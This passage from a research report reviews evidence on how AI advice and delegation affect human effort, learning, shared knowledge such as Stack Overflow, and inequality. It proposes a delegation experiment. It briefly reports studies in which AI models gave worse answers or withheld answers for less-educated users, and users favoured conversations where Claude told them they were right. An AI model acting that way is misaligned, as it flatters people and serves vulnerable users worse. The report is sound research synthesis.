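AI might instead contaminate shared knowledge. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) model people who can do a task themselves, use AI or not do it at all. They focus on *model collapse*, in which AI systems trained on the output of earlier systems become less accurate and less varied. In their model, the effect on welfare depends on how severe the collapse is and how strong an incentive people have to do the task without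 AI. The harm comes from AI getting worse, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model AI can do harm even if it stays perfectly accurate about each person.

### How sharply would people cut their effort?

Nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means people would cut their effort to a sixteenth if the reward halved. In the Nairobi experiment described earlier, students spent about 40% longer on questions when the bonus was a hundred times as large, which implies an elasticity of only about 0.07. But one short session is weak evidence of whether people would study a subject for years.

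Kallel and El Louadi use "elasticity" to mean something different, the response of effort to the accuracy of AI. The two measures can differ greatly. In the worked example, effort falls by three-quarters when AI arrives even though the model's elasticity is 1, because the reward for effort falls by about as much. So a study finding that people try much less hard with AI would not show that the model's elasticity exceeds 4. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing how much people contribute to public sources before and after their employers introduce AI assistants, but they acknowledge that this would not isolate the model's elasticity either.

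The elasticity probably differs between occupations. Doctors must complete years of training whether or not AI gives good advice, and they can lose their licences through negligence. Acemoglu and colleagues say that such requirements make effort less elastic. An amateur investor has no such obligations and may stop reading.

People within an occupation differ too, but the model treats everyone as identical. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, compares the people it leaves out to grandmothers, who use decades of experience to help younger relatives survive. Senior engineers and retired doctors can similarly teach and correct others for reasons mostly unrelated to solving their own problems, so AI advice wouldn't discourage them. Robbins argues that even a small group like this would remove the trap at zero, because some learning would always be added to the shared knowledge.

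The mathematics supports Robbins. In the worked example, people who supplied a twentieth of the original flow of learning would keep general knowledge at about a quarter of its original level on their own. But today's experts were once beginners who learned by solving their own problems. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work interrupts the transfer of skills from experts to novices. If AI prevents beginners from becoming experts, Robbins's safeguard will last only about as long as the current generation of experts.

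People might also spend the saved time on harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if this produced enough new shared knowledge, the model's central mechanism would fail. There is a little evidence from the programming site Stack Overflow. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis of about 9.3 million questions on the site by Neha Sharma and a co-author. After ChatGPT appeared, questions that combined technical topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Acemoglu and colleagues partly allow for such shifts by letting the public benefit of learning fall more slowly than effort does. If halving effort reduced the public benefit by only about 30%, the elasticity needed for a trap would rise from 4 to 8.

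Kallel and El Louadi recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make learners forgetful, and that people voiced similar fears about printing and the internet. They see these false alarms as a reason to doubt the warnings about AI, but they also say that earlier tools mostly stored and spread people's reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning itself.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

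Stack Overflow produces shared knowledge much as the model describes. A programmer asks about her own faulty code, and the public answer helps anyone who later has the same problem. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, programmers have been able to get answers in private.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured what happened over the next six months. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, they compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was still poor at mathematics. Relative to these, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% after six months. The average fall over the whole period was 15%.

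The site has since almost stopped receiving questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives figures from the site's own database. Users asked about 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. They asked 207,204 in March 2014, the peak month, and 1,442 in July 2026. These figures omit deleted questions and people who only read old answers.

The decline began before AI assistants arrived. The yearly number of questions had already fallen by 29% between 2018 and 2022, and users had long complained of hostile moderators. But if the site had kept shrinking at that rate, people would have asked just over a million questions in 2025, about ten times as many as they did. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a smaller site, for programmers who use the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to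 873 in 2025. However, the share of accepted answers written by that site's most highly rated users had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. AI assistants may therefore explain the fall in questions, but not most of the experts' withdrawal, which happened earlier.

Easy questions disappeared fastest from Stack Overflow. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. If the same proportions held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell, from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025. People may have taken their harder problems elsewhere.

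Researchers disagree about who left. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that newer users were the most likely to stop posting, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts. If Burtch and colleagues are right, the site was losing the people who might have become its experts.

Burtch and colleagues found no decline in programmers' groups on Reddit, a general discussion site, and suggested that the groups' stronger social ties protected them. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. They could rule out a fall in posts of more than 3.4% in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. They repeated the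 comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found differences as large as those that other studies had attributed to ChatGPT. This casts doubt on the precise figure of 25% for Stack Overflow, but such differences are much too small to explain the site's near-disappearance by 2026.

Programmers still solve problems, but Kallel and El Louadi suggest that they may now discuss them in private chats and company documents. If so, shared knowledge has moved to places researchers can't see. The community lost nothing if programmers moved to another public forum, but if they moved to private conversations with an AI, other people benefit only if the AI's developer learns from those conversations and passes on the results. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, the developer then owns the data, so knowledge that was once open to everyone becomes a company's property.

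Kallel and El Louadi also use the model to predict that AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they learn. Programming should be among the first to show this, yet AI systems have become much better at it while people largely stopped posting on Stack Overflow. AI can test code by running it, so it depends less on human answers in programming than in law or investing. The decline of Stack Overflow is good evidence that people stop sharing knowledge in public when AI can answer them privately, but it is not evidence that programmers as a group now know less.

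### How this differs from the concern about power

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people still suffer from their own errors. An investor who misjudges the economy loses money, whether or not she has AI. She studies less because the AI has already told her most of what she wanted to know about her own situation, and she can't rebuild the community's general knowledge alone. In Finnveden's limiting case, she would lose nothing by misjudging the economy, because AI would make the decisions for her. If AI supplied both parts of the task in this way, the 37% success rate in the last row of the table would be close to 100%.

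Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period, so the model also has no selection effect through which better-informed people gain wealth or office.

The two mechanisms could reinforce each other. Suppose AI gives advice of precision 2 and also makes nine-tenths of a person's decisions correctly without her. Her reward for learning then falls to about a tenth of what it was with advice alone. With an elasticity of 1, her effort in the worked example, which was 0.19 before AI and 0.05 with advice alone, would fall to about 0.005. In the original model, the loss of general knowledge would hurt rich and powerful people too, so they would have a reason to pay for schools, research and public archives. People whose AI protected them from their own mistakes would have less reason to notice the loss.

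## Experiments on human effort when AI does the work

Economic models predict that people who get good advice from AI will put less work into finding things out. Researchers have tested this on students, programmers, doctors and office workers. Most studies measured either how carefully people check an AI's answers or how well they later do the same task without it. In almost all of them, people who made mistakes still faced whatever consequences the task had, so the results address only parts of Finnveden's concern.

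### Checking an AI's answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, two-thirds of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others.

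People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer about four times out of five. People with access were also more confident than those without it, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

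In another experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% among everyone else. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. But they still answered only 46% of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 81% when it was right.

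This result supports the claim that people take more care when errors have consequences for them, although Shaw and Nave can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Delegation could remove both, since an investor whose AI trades well neither loses money nor learns from a loss that she was wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the financial incentive separately. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and always let people decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%.

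In a later experiment, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and kept their money if they declined to answer. On these terms, answering pays only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. People with access to the AI got 17% right and declined 2% of the time, so they lost an average of about six cents per question. They were nearly twice as confident as people without AI.

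Money made people more careful. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the stakes before every question, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to admit ignorance, but they found no sign of this. Money raised the share of questions people declined by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. Access to AI had a much larger effect, lowering that share by about 30 points.

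In both studies the researchers arranged for the AI to fail, so people who trusted it less did better. With a reliable AI, people who consulted it less because money was at stake would make more mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models often answered all but the hardest of their questions correctly. The experiments are good evidence that people check the AI's answers very little, but this habit would give them more right answers if the AI were usually right.

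People may also check less as AI improves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and her adviser predicts this drop in effort.

### Effort at work, at school and in private life

Surveys of workers have mixed results. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University in which knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. Yao cites a survey of 1,943 American workers in which those who said AI complemented their effort worked harder after it arrived, while those who said it replaced their effort did not. Surveys like these can't establish that AI caused the change, and a worker who spends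 less effort formatting a report may be no less careful about whether it is true.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) analysed 3.2 million learning sessions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving points on a screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds.

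The researchers could not see who used AI, so they looked for signs of it in ALEKS's placement test, which some students take under supervision and others take alone. Students working alone became faster at word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students did not. If students had just become quicker at mathematics, supervision should have made no difference. Most of the authors work for McGraw Hill, which runs ALEKS, but a finding that students learn less on the platform is not in the company's interest.

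This is the strongest evidence that people make less effort when AI can do a task, because it covers ordinary study over several years. It does not show that the students made less effort because not learning had stopped mattering to them. Many of them still had a lot to lose by not learning, since more than 400 American colleges use the placement test to decide which mathematics course a student may take.

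It is harder to measure whether people hand over decisions outside school and work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false belief, and severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

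Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. Others later regretted doing so. People therefore sometimes delegate decisions even when a mistake could hurt them badly. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with at least a moderate risk, which suggests that many of them liked being told what to do or being told they were right.

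These figures are relevant to the claim that AI takes over people's decisions, but they leave out most delegation as this report defines it. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself, so an investor who approved forty sound recommendations without reading the reasons would not appear in their results. They also saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether people checked the answers elsewhere. *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a preprint that calls for more research on the subject, says the evidence that people delegate their deliberation to AI is uneven.

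### Performance without the AI

Someone who produces good work with AI may have learned a lot or nothing. In *Agentivism*, Yan and Gašević (2026) argue that teachers can therefore no longer infer learning from performance, and should look at what people can later explain and do with less help. Several research teams have measured what people can do once the AI is taken away.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the trial covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classes in autumn 2023. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice grades by 48%, but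 when they later worked without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of pupils who had never had AI. The version that gave hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of a similar loss on a larger scale. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. For a student with a 70% chance of answering correctly, that would mean a drop to about 64%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%, because it rests on only 6,698 answers. The students who took these tests also may not be the ones whose study time fell, so the link between less study and worse answers is an inference.

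Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found effects after about ten minutes of AI use. They asked people to solve twelve fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the solutions. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of the final three and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

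But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and someone who knew no fractions could pass that test by copying the AI. So they repeated the experiment with 585 people, checking everyone's ability beforehand. The performance gap persisted, at 71% against 77%, but was about a third of its original size. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weak. Pay did not depend on accuracy in either experiment, so some people may have seen no reason to struggle with the kind of problem the AI had just been solving for them.

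Using AI can reduce how much professionals learn, too. Shen and Tamkin, who did their research through Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, then tested their understanding without AI. Those who had been able to use AI scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster. Their scores varied greatly with how they used it. Those who delegated the coding finished quickest but averaged 39% on the test. A few who had AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. The AI group had only 26 people, and each chose how to use it, so these differences may partly reflect who was keenest to learn.

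Two medical studies suggest that experts can lose skills they already have. Yao reports on a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of doctors whose hospitals introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. Liu and colleagues count this study among those that are largely correlational, since something else may have changed at the same time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of cancer specialists who at first became more productive with AI and then gradually lost expertise.

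A call-centre study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Yao summarises, provides a counterexample. Support workers used an AI assistant that suggested replies. When the assistant broke down, those who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

Most of these studies are evidence of loss of skill, not loss of incentive. The doctors had strong reasons to find adenomas when they worked without AI, and they still found fewer. Delegation can therefore harm people who later need the skill, even when their incentives are unchanged.

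### Trials in which AI raised learning

The largest trial found that AI improved learning, the opposite of what Bastani and colleagues found with an ordinary chatbot. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mainly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They helped instructors design AI tools for their own courses and randomly chose which classes would get them first. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and others had students interview simulated customers or managers. Most required students to attempt a problem before they saw the solution.

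Students in the classes with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams taken without AI, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to above about 63% of classmates. The plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59, so the benefit could be very small or very large. Li and colleagues found no change in attendance, completed homework or other signs of engagement, although these are crude measures of effort. Instructors who redesign a course may also teach it with more energy, and the trial could not separate this effect from that of the AI.

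*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn when AI does all the teaching. 2,383 people answered questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants. Each then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. People taught by AI improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by about as much as those taught by humans. The researchers work at Handshake AI. They gave the second test immediately after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how much people remembered later.

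An hour of AI tutoring with the least expensive model cost about 7 cents, while the researchers put a human tutor's rate at $75. Under the simple rule for when study pays, a lower cost of study lets people delegate more of their decisions before they lose their financial reason to learn. These figures make that realistic for subjects that AI can teach.

Both trials weaken the claim that less effort must lead to worse beliefs, because people can learn more from each hour. They provide less evidence about whether people would choose to spend that hour learning. Northcutt and colleagues excluded participants who made little effort, answered too quickly or kept switching to other windows. This was sensible in a test of teaching quality, but it removed the people Finnveden would worry about. Li and colleagues' students had exams to pass, and their instructors had often designed the AI to withhold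 answers. When Liu and colleagues let people use AI however they liked, and those people had nothing to gain by learning, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers.

### Contests that ban AI

People who compete without AI have a reason to learn from it. The best-known example is the board game Go, in which an AI program beat one of the world's strongest players in 2016. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They judged the moves with a program stronger than any human player. The professionals' decisions improved after AI surpassed them, and they played more moves that nobody had tried before. Yao cites a similar finding for earlier technology, a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year.

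Professional Go players still needed to understand the game after AI arrived, because they had to choose their own moves in matches. Delegation would be more like a tournament in which every player could let the strongest program choose, so someone who understood nothing about Go could do as well as a champion.

Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce any limit on AI use. Some users also entered one of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao could not observe who used AI, so he looked for possible signs of it in practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections.

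After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger traces of AI improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these traces was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no statistically significant slowdown among those who entered the supervised contests. Among recent entrants to the university contest, the teams of those who had moved further towards AI-style practice beforehand tended to score higher, though this result was borderline statistically significant.

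Either the incentive effect or the selection effect could explain the difference. People who expect to compete without AI have a reason to learn from it. Yao favours selection, since the qualifying rounds also ban AI and would eliminate people who had used it to do their practice problems for them. The records can't be used to determine which explanation is right, and a user who solves problems at the first attempt may just be a good programmer.

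A test without AI does not always keep people learning. The Turkish pupils did worse on one, and apparently so did the American students whose placement depended on theirs. One possible reason is that students may find out how well they do alone only once, when it is too late to study differently, whereas contestants find out every few weeks. A test gives people an incentive to learn only if they foresee that ignorance will hurt them, and someone whose AI makes every exercise look easy may not.

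### An experiment on delegation and the cost of error

None of these researchers varied whether a person's beliefs affect that person's power. Marcoccia and colleagues came closest by varying both access to AI and the consequences of error. But their participants made every final decision themselves, and the AI made their decisions worse. In Finnveden's scenario, AI makes the decisions well, and people can be wrong without losing anything. Nobody has tracked a society's epistemic practices through a shift to these conditions either.

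An experiment could test the central mechanism by varying the delegated share, d, separately from the loss a person suffers when her own decision is wrong. Suppose 1,800 people each manage an imaginary bond fund for eight weeks. Every week they receive files on five real governments from the past, with names and dates disguised so that nobody can look up whether the governments defaulted. For each government, a participant reads a one-page summary and can open up to ten more documents, some of which contradict the summary. She then estimates how likely the government is to default and decides whether to buy its bonds.

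She makes her decision before a computer determines whether an accurate AI's decision will replace hers, which happens with probability d. If her decision stands and is wrong, she loses money from an account that the researchers gave her at the start. She sees neither the AI's decision nor its reasons. An AI that explained itself would give her information as well as protect her from her errors, so the researchers would be unable to tell which had changed her behaviour.

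Nine groups of 200 people would take part. The table shows how much a participant in each group should expect to lose by making a wrong decision.

| Delegated share (d) | Loses $0.10 if her own decision is wrong | Loses $0.20 | Loses $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cents | 20 cents | $1 |
| 0.5 | 5 cents | 10 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.9 | 1 cent | 2 cents | 10 cents |

Three of the nine groups have the same expected loss of 10 cents, but AI makes none of the decisions in one, half in another and nine-tenths in the third. If people respond only to the money at stake, these three groups should study the files equally carefully. If the group with the most delegation opens far fewer documents, delegation also reduces effort in some other way, perhaps because people no longer feel responsible. Raising the stakes would then only partly restore their care. If all nine groups read about the same amount,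 the incentive effect is weak, and curiosity or pride probably matters more than money.

The researchers would record how many documents people opened, how long they read and whether they looked at evidence against their first impression. They would measure accuracy by comparing people's stated probabilities with the actual outcomes. They should not pay people separately for accurate probabilities, because that would restore the incentive the experiment is meant to remove. With 200 people in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between any two groups, which is slightly smaller than the effect Li and colleagues found on exam scores.

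Effort could change with little effect on accuracy, as it did in Nairobi, where students who could win a month's income worked longer but hardly did better. If people in the high-delegation groups read half as much as the others but judged defaults equally well, the concern would be much weaker. Unlike the Nairobi students, these participants could seek out new information, so the experiment would test whether more effort improves accuracy when people can do so.

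Two additions would test other parts of the argument. Another 600 people could have AI make nine-tenths of their decisions and read its reasoning after each case. If they then judged new cases better than people who had studied alone, AI would have left them better informed with less effort. In a final week, everyone could work without AI, and a randomly chosen half could earn money for accuracy. This would show whether people who had delegated a lot lacked the motivation or the skill to study.

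The researchers could also study selection by letting participants vote on how to invest money for a group of strangers, with each participant's votes proportional to the money left in their account. Participants who judge badly would lose votes when they make all their own decisions. When AI makes nine-tenths of the decisions, they would keep most of their votes, and their errors would cost the strangers more money. This should be a separate version of the experiment because the votes would give participants another reason to be accurate.

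An experiment that lasts eight weeks and pays a few dollars can't match the length or stakes of a career. Researchers could raise the stakes by running it where the same payments are worth more to participants, as Enke and colleagues did in Kenya. For a longer test, an investment firm that already scores its managers' forecasts could hand trading over to AI in randomly chosen teams a year or two before the rest, and keep asking all the managers for forecasts. The firm would have to stop using forecasts to decide pay and promotion in the teams that had delegated, because otherwise those managers would still be rewarded for accuracy.

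## Who gains knowledge and who keeps power

Finnveden thought that delegation might spread the ability to find things out more equally, even as it weakened people's reasons to form accurate beliefs. A saver with a good AI adviser may act on better information than many bankers had ten years ago, yet understand little about banking and have no say in how the government regulates it. Good advice, understanding and influence have often gone together, because people who wanted expert advice had to become experts or pay one, but AI could give people good advice without the other two.

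### How AI could make expert advice more equal

In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden hoped that cheap copies of trustworthy AI would bring greater equality. A human analyst might have time for only the fifty clients who pay most, while a million people can use copies of the same AI without outbidding one another. In its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank expects low-cost AI to bring scarce expertise to millions of people through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

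Trust matters because most people can't check expert advice. A saver who asks a bank employee about bonds has to wonder whether the employee earns a commission on them. A rich saver can pay a second adviser to check the first. With AI, one thorough inspection could serve everyone who uses the system. A $10 million inspection of a system with 100 million users would cost 10 cents per user.

Free copies don't guarantee equal advice, though. Each copy needs computing power to run, so a rich person can run a thousand copies on a question while a poor person gets a quick answer from one. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects that anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to quickly build strong tools for finding out what is true.

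### Where AI narrows gaps and where it widens them

The best-known evidence that AI narrows performance gaps between workers is the call-centre study mentioned earlier, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It followed 5,172 support workers as an AI assistant came into use. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

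Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen support workers an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Customer ratings rose most for workers who had started with low ones. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back within three days with the same problem. These workers handle several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have kept them away from each chat for longer. The gap between workers therefore narrowed partly because the best ones got worse. On average, customers gave higher ratings but were no less likely to come back with the same problem.

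People in the same job often have similar schooling, so for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Participants diagnosed a problem in an imaginary business and replied to an email from the boss. The better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group without AI, but the gap was only 0.139 with AI, about a quarter as large.

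The researchers then asked people to explain the cause of the problem and recall details without the AI. Less-educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, but 0.2 standard deviations worse than better-educated AI users. People who relied heavily on the AI wrote good replies even with little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard at the task.

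In other studies, people who were already doing well gained most. Cruces and colleagues describe an experiment that gave AI business advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs. Average revenues and profits did not change significantly, but stronger performers gained and weaker ones lost. Studies of software developers conflict. In data on more than 160,000 developers, mainly experienced ones gained, but in field experiments with 4,867, less experienced ones gained more.

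In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. Skill at using AI, meaning the ability to ask precise questions and check the answers, predicted who gained most from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little of this skill benefited little or were even worse off. Students rated their own skill, so the measure may partly reflect confidence.

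Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half their lessons, with pupils working in pairs. These classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead of the others on average, but the gain was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation by which a pupil's starting score was higher. On these figures, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil who started one below would gain about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading ability and familiarity with computers held weaker pupils back.

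AI seems to narrow gaps between people most when it supplies a nearly finished answer, as in customer support. When people have to learn something, or decide which advice suits their own business, they need skills that some have more of than others. The results for software developers don't fully fit this pattern. If the pattern holds, delegation will make people's decisions more equal than their understanding.

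### Unequal access and unequal answers

Many people don't use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people used it in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports second-quarter figures from Microsoft of 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although in proportional terms use grew slightly faster in the South (5.2%) than in the North (4.7%).

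According to an earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, which depends on electricity, an internet connection and computing. Even after allowing for income and internet access, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for AI to learn from.

Use of Anthropic's models is even more uneven. The company's *Economic Index Report* found that Claude use in Singapore was 4.6 times what the country's population would predict, while in Nigeria it was a fifth. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person later increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%. These figures leave out people who use other companies' models.

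People with equal access to AI models may not get equally good answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that all the models it tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English. Sometimes a model withheld an answer that it gave to other users. Developers have since replaced those models.

Anthropic's *Economic Index January 2026 report* (2026) found that when prompts reflected more education, Claude's answers did too. It suggested that better-educated countries might benefit more from AI even if people everywhere used it equally. Claude may give simpler answers to people who write simply, or educated people may just ask harder questions. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the research doesn't really support a *Financial Times* headline saying that rich countries' greater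 use of AI risks deepening inequality.

Experience may help too. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that longer-term users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful answers. They may have improved with practice, or people who got poor answers may have stopped using Claude.

### Two people with the same adviser

Suppose these differences disappeared and everyone had an equally good adviser. Rosa has $10,000 and Walter has $1 million. They bet against each other in the simple market described earlier, on an event with a 60% chance of happening each round. One of them knows the true chance, and the other thinks it is 80%. Their AI advisers both know the true chance. The table shows how much money each person has after 50 rounds if the event happens 30 times.

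| Who knows the true chance | Who places the bets | Rosa's money | Walter's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Rosa and Walter | $658,000 | $352,000 |
| Rosa | AI places 90% | $10,400 | $999,600 |
| Rosa | AI places all | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Walter | Rosa and Walter | $54 | $1,009,946 |
| Walter | AI places 90% | $9,600 | $1,000,400 |
| Walter | AI places all | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

If Rosa knows the true odds and neither of them uses AI, she overtakes Walter after about 44 rounds on average. If AI places nine-tenths of their bets, she needs about 5,500 rounds. If AI places all of them, she never catches up. Walter can then go on believing the wrong odds and still have a hundred times as much money as Rosa to spend on newspapers and political campaigns.

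Equal advice also protects Rosa from losing nearly everything if she is the one who is wrong. Poorer people may benefit from this protection more often than they lose a chance to overtake anyone, since few people have ever become rich by judging odds better than their rivals. And much good advice has nothing to do with beating others. If AI correctly diagnoses Rosa's illness, she benefits just as much when Walter gets a correct diagnosis too.

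When people compete, knowledge that everyone has gives nobody an advantage. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that widespread use of AI makes highly skilled workers harder to tell apart from others, which increases competition and reduces the extra pay for skill. This would make hard study less useful to a poor student who hopes to stand out. AI can also let more people compete without changing who does best. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that AI has led more people to start businesses alone, while teams still account for most high-quality ventures.

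The advisers might not stay equal, because better advice is worth more to people with more money. Suppose a premium adviser costs $5,000 a year and raises the return on savings by one percentage point. It would earn Walter an extra $10,000 a year and Rosa an extra $100, so only Walter would buy it. Having the best model may matter less for ordinary learning. Northcutt and colleagues compared 13 AI tutors among 285 of the strongest mathematics students and found no clear difference in how much the students learned, although each tutor taught only a few of them.

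Even if both earn 5% a year, Walter receives $50,000 and Rosa receives $500. Unless he spends his fortune or gives it away, Rosa can catch up only by saving from her wages.

### Would powerful people stay well informed?

Walter's errors matter more than Rosa's because he has more money to act on them. People like him might keep good epistemic practices while others lose them. They can afford the best AI and staff to check it. Many also have powerful rivals, so they could still lose a lot by choosing a bad system or giving it a foolish goal.

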